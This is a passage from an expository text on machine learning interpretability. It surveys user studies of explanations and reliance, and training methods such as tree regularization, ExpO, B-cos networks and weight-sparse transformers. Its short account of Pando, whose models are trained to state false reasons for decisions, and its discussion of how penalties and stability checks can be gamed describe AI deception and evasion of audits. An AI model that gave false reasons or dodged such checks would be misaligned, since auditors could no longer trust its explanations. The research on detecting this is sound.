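*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. For some, the model used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used eight. Some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while the rest saw only the inputs and the prediction. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

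In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who could see the weights of the two-variable model came closest, while those who could see all eight weights did worse than even those who saw none. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, cites a similar result from a study of 100 people, in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

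In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) got a less encouraging result for simple models. They surveyed 168 people who worked in education and 168 in real estate. The education models predicted whether a student would fail, and the housing models predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant worked with one interpretable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP scores. For each model, participants predicted its output for one case and named the variable that mattered most to the model overall.

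Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either the education task or the housing task. People predicted the output best with the forest alone in education and with the forest plus SHAP in housing. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

People did worst at naming the most important variable when they had a decision tree, because they often picked the variable at the top. That is a mistake because a tree has to split on one variable first even when two matter equally, as income and credit history do in the loan rule from the first section. All participants had also seen a list of each variable's importance, so some of them seem to have relied on the diagram even though they already had the answer.

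That list weakens the comparison because it gave even the plain black box an explanation. Each person also predicted only one output per model, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Bell and colleagues doubt their second task because they showed people a single case but asked about the whole model. The surveys are good evidence that people can misread a tree, but weak evidence that a random forest is as easy to predict as a short formula.

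Bell and colleagues also measured how much less accurate the simpler models were. Schools could tutor only a quarter of students, and assessors could inspect only a quarter of houses, so the researchers used precision, here the share of correct positives among the 25% of cases that a model ranked highest.

| Task and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Education, overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
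| Education, precision in the top 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Housing, overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Housing, precision in the top 25% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The one large gap comes from XGBoost, a boosted-tree method that participants never saw. The random forest they worked with had a precision of 0.78 on the housing data, the same as the decision tree's. The study therefore doesn't show that people can follow XGBoost, the more accurate black box, as easily as the decision tree.

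### Knowing when to rely on it

Suppose a person has to choose between two answers and an AI recommends one. The person's accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a is the probability that the person accepts correct advice, and b is the probability that they accept wrong advice. If p is 0.87, a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, the person is right about 75% of the time. If an explanation raises both a and b by 0.1, accuracy rises to about 82%, although the person has become no better at telling good advice from bad. Accepting everything would give 87%.

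When an AI is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades people to agree with it can look useful in an experiment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists over-reliance and under-reliance separately from agreement with the AI.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that across earlier studies, explanations had improved people's decisions, but the AI would have done better alone. For example, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time by themselves and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

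They therefore ran new experiments with 1,626 people, using an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words picked out by LIME. For the LSAT, a researcher used a preparation book to write a short argument for each possible answer.

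On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw the AI's answer and confidence score, they reached 89%, so each made up for some of the other's mistakes. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other two tasks, help from the AI also improved accuracy, and explanations added nothing measurable beyond the confidence score.

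Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on beer reviews and the LSAT, less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would offset a loss of about five points on the other eight.

Better explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy, even when a researcher chose the most convincing phrases by hand. Another version also showed evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Still, on beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw this version with hand-picked phrases called the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

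A faithful explanation can also mislead in this way. If a model calls a negative review positive because of an enthusiastic opening sentence, highlighting that sentence accurately shows what the model relied on, but it can also lead the reader to stop before the complaint at the end. A faithful explanation shows why the model gave its answer, and the reader still has to judge whether that was a good reason. The LSAT explanations differ because they gave arguments for an answer without describing the model's computation.

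The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about five points better than those who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily recognise the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to trust it less. If so, the harm from explanations depends partly on how well people can do the task themselves.

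Simple models did not solve the reliance problem either. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-variable formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-variable black box. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-variable formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this.

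To check the result with another measure, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 new participants for a price before and after they saw the model's prediction. They then computed

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000, the weight is 0.5. Again, the weight did not differ significantly between the two-variable formula and the eight-variable black box. Calling the black box a "human expert" did not change it significantly either.

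### Noticing its mistakes

The apartment experiments also tested whether people would correct a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

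In the third experiment, where people had already written down their own price for every apartment, the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two explanations. The weights may have distracted people from the odd layout. Or people may have stayed close to the number they had just written down, which in the first two experiments was their guess at the model's prediction.

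The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed that guess, but people who saw the weights still did worse, so the guess can't be the whole explanation. When the screen warned that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, however, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. This fits the idea that the weights distracted people, though a warning might also help for other reasons. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's workings until users ask to see them.

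These participants were members of the public, and specialists might do better. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested data scientists, who are supposed to use these tools to find faults. The researchers gave 11 of them census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was either an additive model shown with its own plots or a boosted-tree model shown with SHAP plots. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average.

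On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, even though the predictions jumped at 38. One saw the jump, couldn't think of a reason for it, and concluded that it made sense because the plot clearly showed it. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those given the additive model read its plots more accurately and with less mental effort than those given SHAP read SHAP's. This is direct evidence for the interpretable model, since the two models were almost equally accurate on the test data. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the additive pneumonia model, was one of the researchers, but the team had registered this comparison in advance.

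Few people understood either set of plots well. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score meant in the plot of a single prediction, and about half did not understand it at all. For some participants, the researchers rearranged the variable names so that the least important variables appeared most important. This made people less confident that the model was reasonable, more so with the additive model than with SHAP. But it did not significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. Across the survey, about two thirds rated its readiness highly.

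More experienced people read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This suggests training could help, although Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. An additive model's plots show its whole calculation, but they are useful only to people who know what the axes mean.

### Newer experiments and language models

Newer work gives these results some support, much of it indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people checked factual claims with an AI's help. Some saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, some an explanation of its uncertainty, and some only a number for its uncertainty. Everyone could open the documents the AI had used.

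People who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the documents. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations encourage acceptance, but it doesn't show which came first, since people who already trust the AI may be more willing to read what it writes. The result does suggest giving people the documents as well as the explanation, so that they have evidence to check the AI against.

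The 2025 review also reports that user studies often give inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and performance. A single verdict on whether explanations "work" would therefore hide these inconsistencies.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) explores a cheaper way to run such studies, using language models as participants. One prompt tells the model to pretend to have some technical knowledge, shows it five labelled examples from census data, and asks it to classify a new case. The paper compares how the conditions rank for the models and for people. It cautions that not all the differences between conditions were significant in the human data, and that its plots do not establish that the models reproduce results where people showed no significant difference. Simulated participants therefore can't yet confirm the main findings of Bell or Bansal and their colleagues, which are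 largely findings of no significant difference.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures how well the outcome can be predicted from the explanations alone, without human participants. It scores each predictor by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box scored 0.917, an additive model trained on the same task 0.900, and a predictor built from SHAP explanations 0.895. SHAP scores can therefore carry nearly as much information about the task as a readable model does. But a program extracted that information, and people may extract less, since the data scientists in Kaur's survey had trouble reading a single plot axis.

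### What auditors and developers need

Defenders of readable models can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong people on the wrong task. A list of weights is of little use to somebody pricing one apartment, but it is useful to a developer looking for faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make this point about their own work. They could design the three-bathroom trap because they could see how much weight the model gave to bathrooms, and they say this analysis would have been harder with a black box. They add that policymakers may want to see a court's model to make sure it doesn't use race or a stand-in for race, whether or not seeing it improves anybody's daily decisions.

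The reply is good, and it also applies to post hoc methods. The students who learned from LIME that a classifier relied on snow were inspecting a model, too. But Kaur and colleagues' participants missed most of the planted problems, even though they were developers. Access to a model's workings makes a fault easier to find for someone who is looking for it and knows how to read the display, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will look.

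Auditors of language models may also face a model that gives false reasons for its decisions. *Pando* (2026) recreates this situation by training models to make yes/no decisions according to a hidden rule. Some models also give the true reason for each decision, some give a false one, and some give none. Evaluators are tested on how well they can predict a model's decisions on new cases, the same ability that the apartment experiments measured in lay users. Auditors most need methods that look inside a model when its stated reasons are missing or wrong, because these methods add nothing if questioning the model reveals the rule.

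Doctors and patients have different needs. Grote cites several studies in which faulty algorithmic diagnoses misled clinicians, and notes that junior doctors tend to defer to the model. Doctors therefore need to know when to overrule it, and they have little time to work that out. Grote doubts that patients would benefit from explanations of individual predictions, because interpreting charts and statistics is too much of a burden. He would rather they learn how the model works in general terms, from a doctor or a consent form.

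## How can a model be trained to suit an explanation method?

A developer may find no readable model that predicts well enough, yet have little confidence in what LIME or a gradient shows about an ordinary network. One option is to keep the flexible network but train it so that a chosen kind of explanation fits it well. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, point out that a network can often reach similar accuracy with quite different weights. Ordinary training has no reason to settle on the version that is easiest to explain, so the developer supplies one by minimising

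prediction loss + λ × penalty for poor explainability

This objective has the same form as the one used to produce sparse trees and scoring systems, but it penalizes how badly the explanation fits rather than the size of the model, so the network can keep all its weights.

Suppose the developer wants to explain a model of the loan rule with a single linear formula, and the penalty, weighted by λ, is the average squared difference between the model and the best such formula. The loan rule is the sum of an additive fit and a pairwise term. A linear formula can reproduce the additive fit exactly but none of the pairwise term, so training keeps the additive fit unchanged and shrinks the pairwise term to 1/(1 + λ) of its size. A larger λ therefore makes the formula match the model more closely but makes the model a less accurate copy of the loan rule.

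| λ | Output, both good | Output, one good | Output, neither good | Prediction loss | Explanation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| 3 | 13/16 | 3/16 | −3/16 | 9/256 | 1/256 |
| very large | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/16 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 1/2, the outputs in every row lead to the right decisions, so the better explanation has a drawback only if the lender uses the output as a number.

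### A short tree that imitates the network

Wu and colleagues wanted networks that a person could approximate with a small decision tree. To compute their penalty, they fit a tree to the network's yes/no predictions and calculate the average number of tests the tree applies to a case. For the loan rule, the tree tests income first, and credit history only if income is good. Half of the applicants need two tests and the other half need one, so the average path length is 1.5.

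Most small changes to the main network's weights leave the tree unchanged, so training has no slope to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length from all of the main network's weights. It learns from pairs of weights and true path lengths collected while the main network trains, plus some randomly chosen weights. They discard older pairs as the main network changes. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so training can follow its slope.

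They tested the method on networks that read time series, including hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. When the trees imitating the networks had an average path length of two to ten, the networks' AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with ordinary penalties on the size of the weights. The networks also usually beat decision trees trained directly on the data. Training took less than twice as long as with an ordinary penalty.

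A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because its variables all measure how well a patient is breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital looked odd to him because it gave a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure and a low risk to some who had it. These predictions led to hypotheses about variables missing from the records.

The network still makes the predictions, and the tree is a surrogate model. The two agreed on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, where the tree's prediction differs from the network's for about one patient in five. Rudin objects to this situation, since a doctor can't tell which patients those are. The comparison with directly trained trees is also a little generous to the network, because it pairs the network's accuracy with the imitating tree's simplicity. A doctor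 who works through the imitating tree by hand gets that tree's accuracy instead.

Where a single tree fits poorly, one option is to use separate trees for contexts that people define in advance, so that each tree covers less. Wu and Parbhoo (2019) do this in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*. Another option is to use the network only to improve on another model's predictions. Wu and colleagues also did this, combining a network with a hidden Markov model that sorts the hours of a patient's stay into a few states that people can inspect. For ventilation, the combination reached an AUC of 0.88 with an average path length of 28, while a network alone needed 60.

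### Making local explanations fit

LIME's local linear model fits badly if the network curves too much near the case being explained. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) introduces ExpO, a method that penalizes the network for this poor fit during training. For each training case, ExpO picks random points nearby, runs the network on them, and fits a linear model to the results. The penalty is the average squared error of that fit. Every step is differentiable, so ExpO needs no second network to estimate the penalty.

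The method needs more nearby points than input variables, because otherwise a linear model can fit the points perfectly whatever the network outputs. This becomes slow with many variables, so Plumb and colleagues also offer a faster version that varies one randomly chosen variable at a time.

On seven regression datasets, ExpO often cut the errors of post hoc explanations for new cases by more than half, and the smallest reductions were around 25%. Prediction error fell on three of the datasets and stayed about the same on the others. On wine quality, for example, LIME's error dropped from 0.033 to 0.0025, while the prediction error went from 0.65 to 0.64. Ordinary penalties on the size of the weights did not have this effect.

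The gain in explainability came with no apparent loss of accuracy, partly because the researchers chose the λ with the best prediction loss on held-out data, which rules out any value that greatly reduces accuracy. On a breast cancer dataset, they also raised λ until accuracy suffered, and LIME's error fell from 0.1 to 0.0035. There is a trade-off, but on these datasets a network can become much easier to explain before its accuracy suffers noticeably.

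Plumb and colleagues also checked whether the better fit helped people. Participants had to bring a predicted house price into a target range by changing one variable at a time, with a new explanation after each change. The researchers dropped six of the 60 for what looked like random clicking. The other 54 needed 8 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Twenty-eight found the ExpO explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary ones, and 15 had no preference. Some of those who preferred the ordinary network probably benefited from its poor explanations, because the price sometimes jumped into the range unexpectedly.

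The task was to work out what happens if one variable changes, which a refused applicant wants to know and often can't learn from SHAP scores. The study is therefore good evidence that ExpO helps with a useful question. It can't show whether ExpO helps people notice that a model is unreasonable, because the researchers hid the variables' names so that nobody could rely on knowledge of houses.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

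Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use explanations for a different purpose, which is to change what the network relies on. Somebody first marks the inputs that should not matter for a given case. The penalty is then

Σ (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

where A_nd is 1 if input d is marked for case n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network gives to class k. The penalty grows if a small change in a marked input would change the predicted probabilities.

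To test this, the researchers added a small gray patch to a corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When they marked the patches, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same kind of network reaches on digits without patches.

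A developer can't choose λ here by checking accuracy on held-out training data, because that data contains the same misleading patches. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the prediction loss and the penalty term are about equal. Developers also don't have to mark every training example. In an experiment with small colour images, a network switched from one valid rule to another when about 5% of the images were marked. Marking fifty images, or 0.2%, was enough if every training batch included some of them.

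When nobody knows in advance which inputs are misleading, the researchers train a network, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, and train another network not to rely on them. On the digits, one repetition was enough to produce a network that the patches did not mislead. Each repetition produces a model that works differently, often with about the same accuracy, so the procedure can be used to explore a neural network's Rashomon set. An expert still has to decide which model bases its predictions on the right reasons.

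### Self-explaining networks

A developer can also build the network to compute its own explanation as part of making a prediction, whereas a penalty leaves the explanation outside the model. Gao and colleagues classify two such designs, self-explaining networks and B-cos networks, as interpretable by design. They report that models in this family typically have less expressive power and train less efficiently.

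A self-explaining network, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, has the form

f(x) = θ(x) · h(x) = Σ θ_i(x) × h_i(x)

Here h(x) lists how strongly each of a few concepts is present, and θ(x) gives each concept a coefficient. The model has the form of a linear model, except that neural networks compute the coefficients separately for each case.

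This form guarantees very little by itself. If the concepts are simply income and credit history, at least three choices of coefficients compute the loan rule exactly:

| Coefficients (income, credit history) | For an approved applicant |
|---|---|
| credit, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, income | 0, 1 |
| credit/2, income/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

An approved applicant could therefore learn that income accounted for all, half or none of the decision, depending on which model was used, even though the models make the same decision on every loan. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints the design is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

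Their constraint is a stability penalty,

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)‖

where J(x) contains the rates at which the concepts change with the inputs. The penalty is small if the coefficients correctly predict the effect of a small change. If we treat the loan rule as the smooth product income × credit, both gradients are 1 for the approved applicant. The first two choices in the table then have a penalty of 1, and the even split has about 0.71. Training would favour the even split, although even that understates what a small change in either variable would do.

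On handwritten digits, the self-explaining network's accuracy was 99.11% with λ at 0 and 98.7% at the highest value tested. On the COMPAS data, its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. The network's coefficients also changed much less between similar inputs than the attributions of LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods did. That comparison favours the network because only the network was trained directly to keep its explanations stable.

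Plumb and colleagues report that the self-explaining design seriously reduced accuracy on the breast cancer data. They also report that an ExpO network could be either more accurate than the self-explaining network, or equally accurate and easier for LIME to explain. But LIME is an odd way to evaluate a network that supplies its own explanations, and the explanation error was even smaller when the network's own explanations were used.

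For images, the network learns its concepts, rather than using pixels, by being trained to reconstruct each image from a few of them. A person then interprets each concept by looking at the training images that activate it most. One concept in the digit network seemed to stand for the diagonal stroke of a 7. As in a concept bottleneck, the layers that detect the concepts remain opaque, and here nobody named the concepts beforehand.

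### B-cos networks

The weighted sum in an ordinary neuron equals ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(x, w), the length of the weight vector times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fix the length of the weight vector at 1 and raise the cosine to a power B:

‖x‖ × |cos(x, w)|^B × sign of cos(x, w)

If B is 2, an input whose cosine with the weights is 0.9 produces an output of 0.81 × ‖x‖, and one with a cosine of 0.5 produces 0.25 × ‖x‖. A neuron reaches its maximum only when its weights point in the same direction as the input. Since training rewards large outputs for the correct class, it pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that identify that class. The objective contains no separate penalty. B plays a role similar to that of λ, since higher values put more pressure on the weights to align.

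To explain a prediction, Böhle and colleagues treat each neuron as linear, with its weights multiplied by |cos(x, w)|^(B−1). For a given input this factor is just a number, so all the layers collapse into a single linear step:

f(x) = W(x) x

Each pixel contributes its weight in W(x) times its value, and the contributions add up exactly to the output.

An exact summary isn't necessarily useful. Ordinary networks that use the zero cut-off and have no added constants, such as the two-unit loan network, also have an exact linear summary. For an approved applicant, the loan network's summary attributes the whole output to credit history and none to income. In a B-cos network, the alignment is supposed to make the summary readable, so that a plot of the weights looks like the object in the photograph.

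Böhle and colleagues converted four standard kinds of image network. They report similar accuracy on ImageNet and explanations that scored better than those from other methods on the measures they used. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the approach to transformers for images and presents it as a way to make many kinds of network more interpretable with little downside.

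People might misread the contributions, because a feature that contributes 0 can still affect the output. Take one B-cos neuron with B = 2, a weight of 1 on income and a weight of 0 on credit history. For good income and bad credit, its output is 1. For good income and good credit, it is about 0.71, because the input no longer points in the same direction as the weights. Credit history contributes exactly 0 in both cases, yet changing it changes the output. W(x) correctly divides up the output for one input, but it doesn't show how W(x) itself would change for another.

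Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models such as BERT in *B-cos LM*. They remove the constants that each layer adds, replace the ordinary neurons with B-cos neurons at B = 1.5, and fine-tune the modified model directly on a task. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was about one percentage point lower on news topics and hate speech, and 4.21 points lower on film reviews. These losses may be different for models that write text, because BERT is very small by current standards and all three tasks only involve assigning a label to a text.

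Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by masking the words that an explanation ranked highest and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For the B-cos model's own explanations, the average fall was 64 points on news, 75 on film reviews and 60 on hate speech. The best post hoc methods applied to the same model reached 58, 70 and 45. Wang and colleagues also report that people found the B-cos explanations easier to interpret.

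### Models that allow faithfulness to be measured

In masking tests, as in other deletion methods, a model may react mainly to the unfamiliar gaps. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention this problem for images, where researchers have to replace pixels with black or average values. In their design, setting a concept's coefficient to zero removes the concept cleanly, which they consider an advantage.

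Madsen, Lakkaraju, Reddy and Chandar (2024) generalise this idea in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*. They argue that the dispute between the two routes is about how to ensure faithfulness, and that neither route does so reliably. The alternatives they discuss include training models so that explanations become faithful, and designing models so that people can easily measure whether an explanation is faithful. The second approach requires a model to respond sensibly to the faithfulness test, but not to be readable. The masked training of Madsen, Ismail and colleagues is meant to ensure such a response.

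Training a model so that explanations of it can be reliably tested for faithfulness is an attractive compromise. It is less demanding than making the model fully readable, and it lets developers compare many explanations and keep the best. But if every explanation method scores badly, developers still have no good explanation. The test also doesn't measure whether people will understand a faithful explanation.

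Wang and colleagues tried another way to avoid the problem of gaps, using a test that removes no words. They joined passages from different classes, such as news stories on different topics, and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the passage from that class. The test resembles Yona and Greenfeld's test with pasted photographs.

### Lower penalties without better understanding

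The main objection to these methods is that training lowers whatever the penalty measures, which may not make the model easier to understand. Wang and colleagues raise this objection against penalties in general, saying their effect on the quality of explanations is "not guaranteed", and prefer to change the architecture. But the objection applies to each architecture as well as to each penalty described above.

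An explanation method's error can fall simply because the model's outputs shrink. Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Accuracy went from 83.0% to 83.4%, and LIME's squared error for one of the model's two logits fell from 0.182 to 0.051. Halving both logits would have reduced the error slightly more, to a quarter, without changing any decision or making the model simpler. The prediction loss discourages such shrinking because smaller logits make the model less confident, and there is no evidence that this happened. The raw error can't rule it out, but dividing that error by the variance of the model's outputs would remove the effect of scale.

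The penalty on gradients has a different gap, because it looks only at tiny changes. Suppose a lender marks postcode, coded 0 or 1, as irrelevant, and a network computes

max(0, 4 × postcode − 1.5) − max(0, 4 × postcode − 2.5)

A loan model could use a function of postcode that is 0 for one postcode and 1 for the other, and flat around both values. Its gradient is zero for every real applicant, so the penalty is zero, but postcode can still decide the loan. An auditor can catch this by switching the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes. A network could also infer postcode from an unmarked variable, and catching that requires test data in which the two are no longer correlated. Ross and colleagues made the gray patches in their test images random for this reason, so their result is convincing evidence of how the network behaved and doesn't depend on the penalty.

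In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) noticed that the stability penalty for self-explaining networks applies to the coefficients θ(x) but not to the step that detects the concepts. They demonstrated this gap by making small changes to an image of a 9 that kept the prediction the same but moved the image's concepts close to those of a 2. They also attacked a related network that compares each digit with 15 learned prototypes. Its coefficients are constant, so its instability score is zero, the best possible. After the attack, an image that the network still classified as a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 0.

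The prediction could stay the same because the last layer weighs all 15 distances, while a person naturally looks at the nearest prototype. The instability score was accurate for the part it covered. Zheng and colleagues suggest extending the stability requirement to the concepts or training the network on such attacks. Running the attack is also a useful check before relying on the design.

Another check is to apply explanation methods that were not used in training. ExpO does fairly well here, since it also improved MAPLE's explanations, and MAPLE chooses its neighbourhoods differently from LIME. But MAPLE also fits local linear models, so it is closely related to the penalty. The table shows broader results from Wang and colleagues, given as the percentage of positive attribution that fell on the right passage in their joined texts.

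| Explanation | Model | News | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | B-cos BERT | 88 | 70 | 78 |
| Shapley sampling | ordinary BERT | 83 | 71 | 67 |
| Shapley sampling | B-cos BERT | 53 | 52 | 65 |
| LIME | ordinary BERT | 80 | 60 | 58 |
| LIME | B-cos BERT | 79 | 60 | 59 |

The B-cos model's own explanations are the best on two of the three tasks and about level with Shapley sampling on the third. But the conversion hardly affected LIME, and it made Shapley sampling much worse on news and film reviews. B-cos training therefore improved one explanation of the model without making it easier to explain in general. An auditor who compared both models using a Shapley method would conclude that the B-cos model was more opaque.

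Researchers met the same problem in 2026 when they trained the explainer instead of the model. The explanations of some early natural language autoencoders turned into gibberish even as scores improved, but people could see that the text had gone wrong. A set of coefficients or a small tree that no longer matches the model looks as tidy as one that does.

For that reason, the measure a developer trains on is weak evidence of how good the explanations are after training. Better evidence comes from tests the training did not reward, such as changing an input and watching the output, or giving people a task to do with the explanations, as Plumb and colleagues did. They also warn that ExpO doesn't protect local explanations from deliberate manipulation or keep them from making people trust a model too much.

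## What do sparse training and circuit analysis achieve together?

Researchers can also train a network to suit circuit analysis. In an ordinary language model, even a simple behaviour can involve a huge number of connections. A team at OpenAI tried to avoid this tangle by training models with far fewer connections in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced almost all of a model's weights to zero, then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 small tasks. (This is Leo Gao, not the Gao who led the survey of interpretable language models.)

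In a dense model, where almost no weights are zero, a neuron connects to thousands of others, so training can spread one concept over many neurons, as in superposition. This is much harder when a neuron has only a few connections. A weight-sparse model limits the connections themselves, while sparse autoencoders limit how many features are active at once but still allow any number of interference weights between two features.

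### Training with few connections

The models have roughly the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and are trained on Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the number of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Zeroed weights still receive updates, so a weight can become nonzero again if its update makes it one of the largest. Activations have a looser limit, and about one in four may be nonzero.

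This limit serves the same purpose as λ in a penalty on model size, but the developer sets the size directly. In a small test, Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, and it gave slightly higher losses at every level of sparsity.

The two loan networks from the first section, which do equally well under ordinary training, show why a limit on nonzero weights might help. The two-unit network uses five nonzero weights. The one-unit network, income + credit − 1, uses three numbers, or four if we count the weight that passes the result to the output. A limit of four would rule out the confusing network and allow the clear one. In a large model, nobody can list the alternatives this way, and a sparse network could still be hard to read, so Gao and colleagues had to test whether the limit helps.

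One part of the model is dense by design. This table raises or lowers the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. It is easy for people to read, and it means the few nonzero weights in the rest of the model don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

### Pruning to the smallest circuit

In each of the 20 tasks, the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one task, it has to continue a loop with "in" if it is a "for" loop and with a colon if it is a "while" loop.

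To find a task's circuit, the researchers treat the network as a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel, meaning one number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Every node gets a mask that either keeps it or fixes it at its average activation over the training text. The search then minimises

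task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how much each extra node counts. A mask is either on or off, so it has no slope for the search to follow. Gao and colleagues get around this by using the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when they update the masks. They stop at the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

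The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. When the researchers removed only the circuit from a model, performance on the task collapsed.

The figure of 16 counts edges, but the masks remove nodes, so a dense circuit keeps every weight between the remaining nodes, including weights that may hardly matter. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be better. This way of counting may explain some of the gap, but anyone reading the dense circuit still has to work out which weights matter.

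### How one model closes a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The model's circuit for this task depends on an attention head, which decides how much information to take from each earlier token. The current token produces a query q, and each earlier token j has a key k_j and a value v_j. The head computes

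share of token j = exp(q × k_j) / Σ exp(q × k_i)

output = Σ (share of token j) × v_j

The circuit works in four steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head takes most of its information from the opening mark.
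4. The head copies the value from there. A positive result raises the score of the double mark, and a negative one raises the score of the single mark.

For example, suppose q × k is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The mark's share of the attention is then about 0.95. If the value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head's output is about 0.95 for a double mark and −0.95 for a single one.

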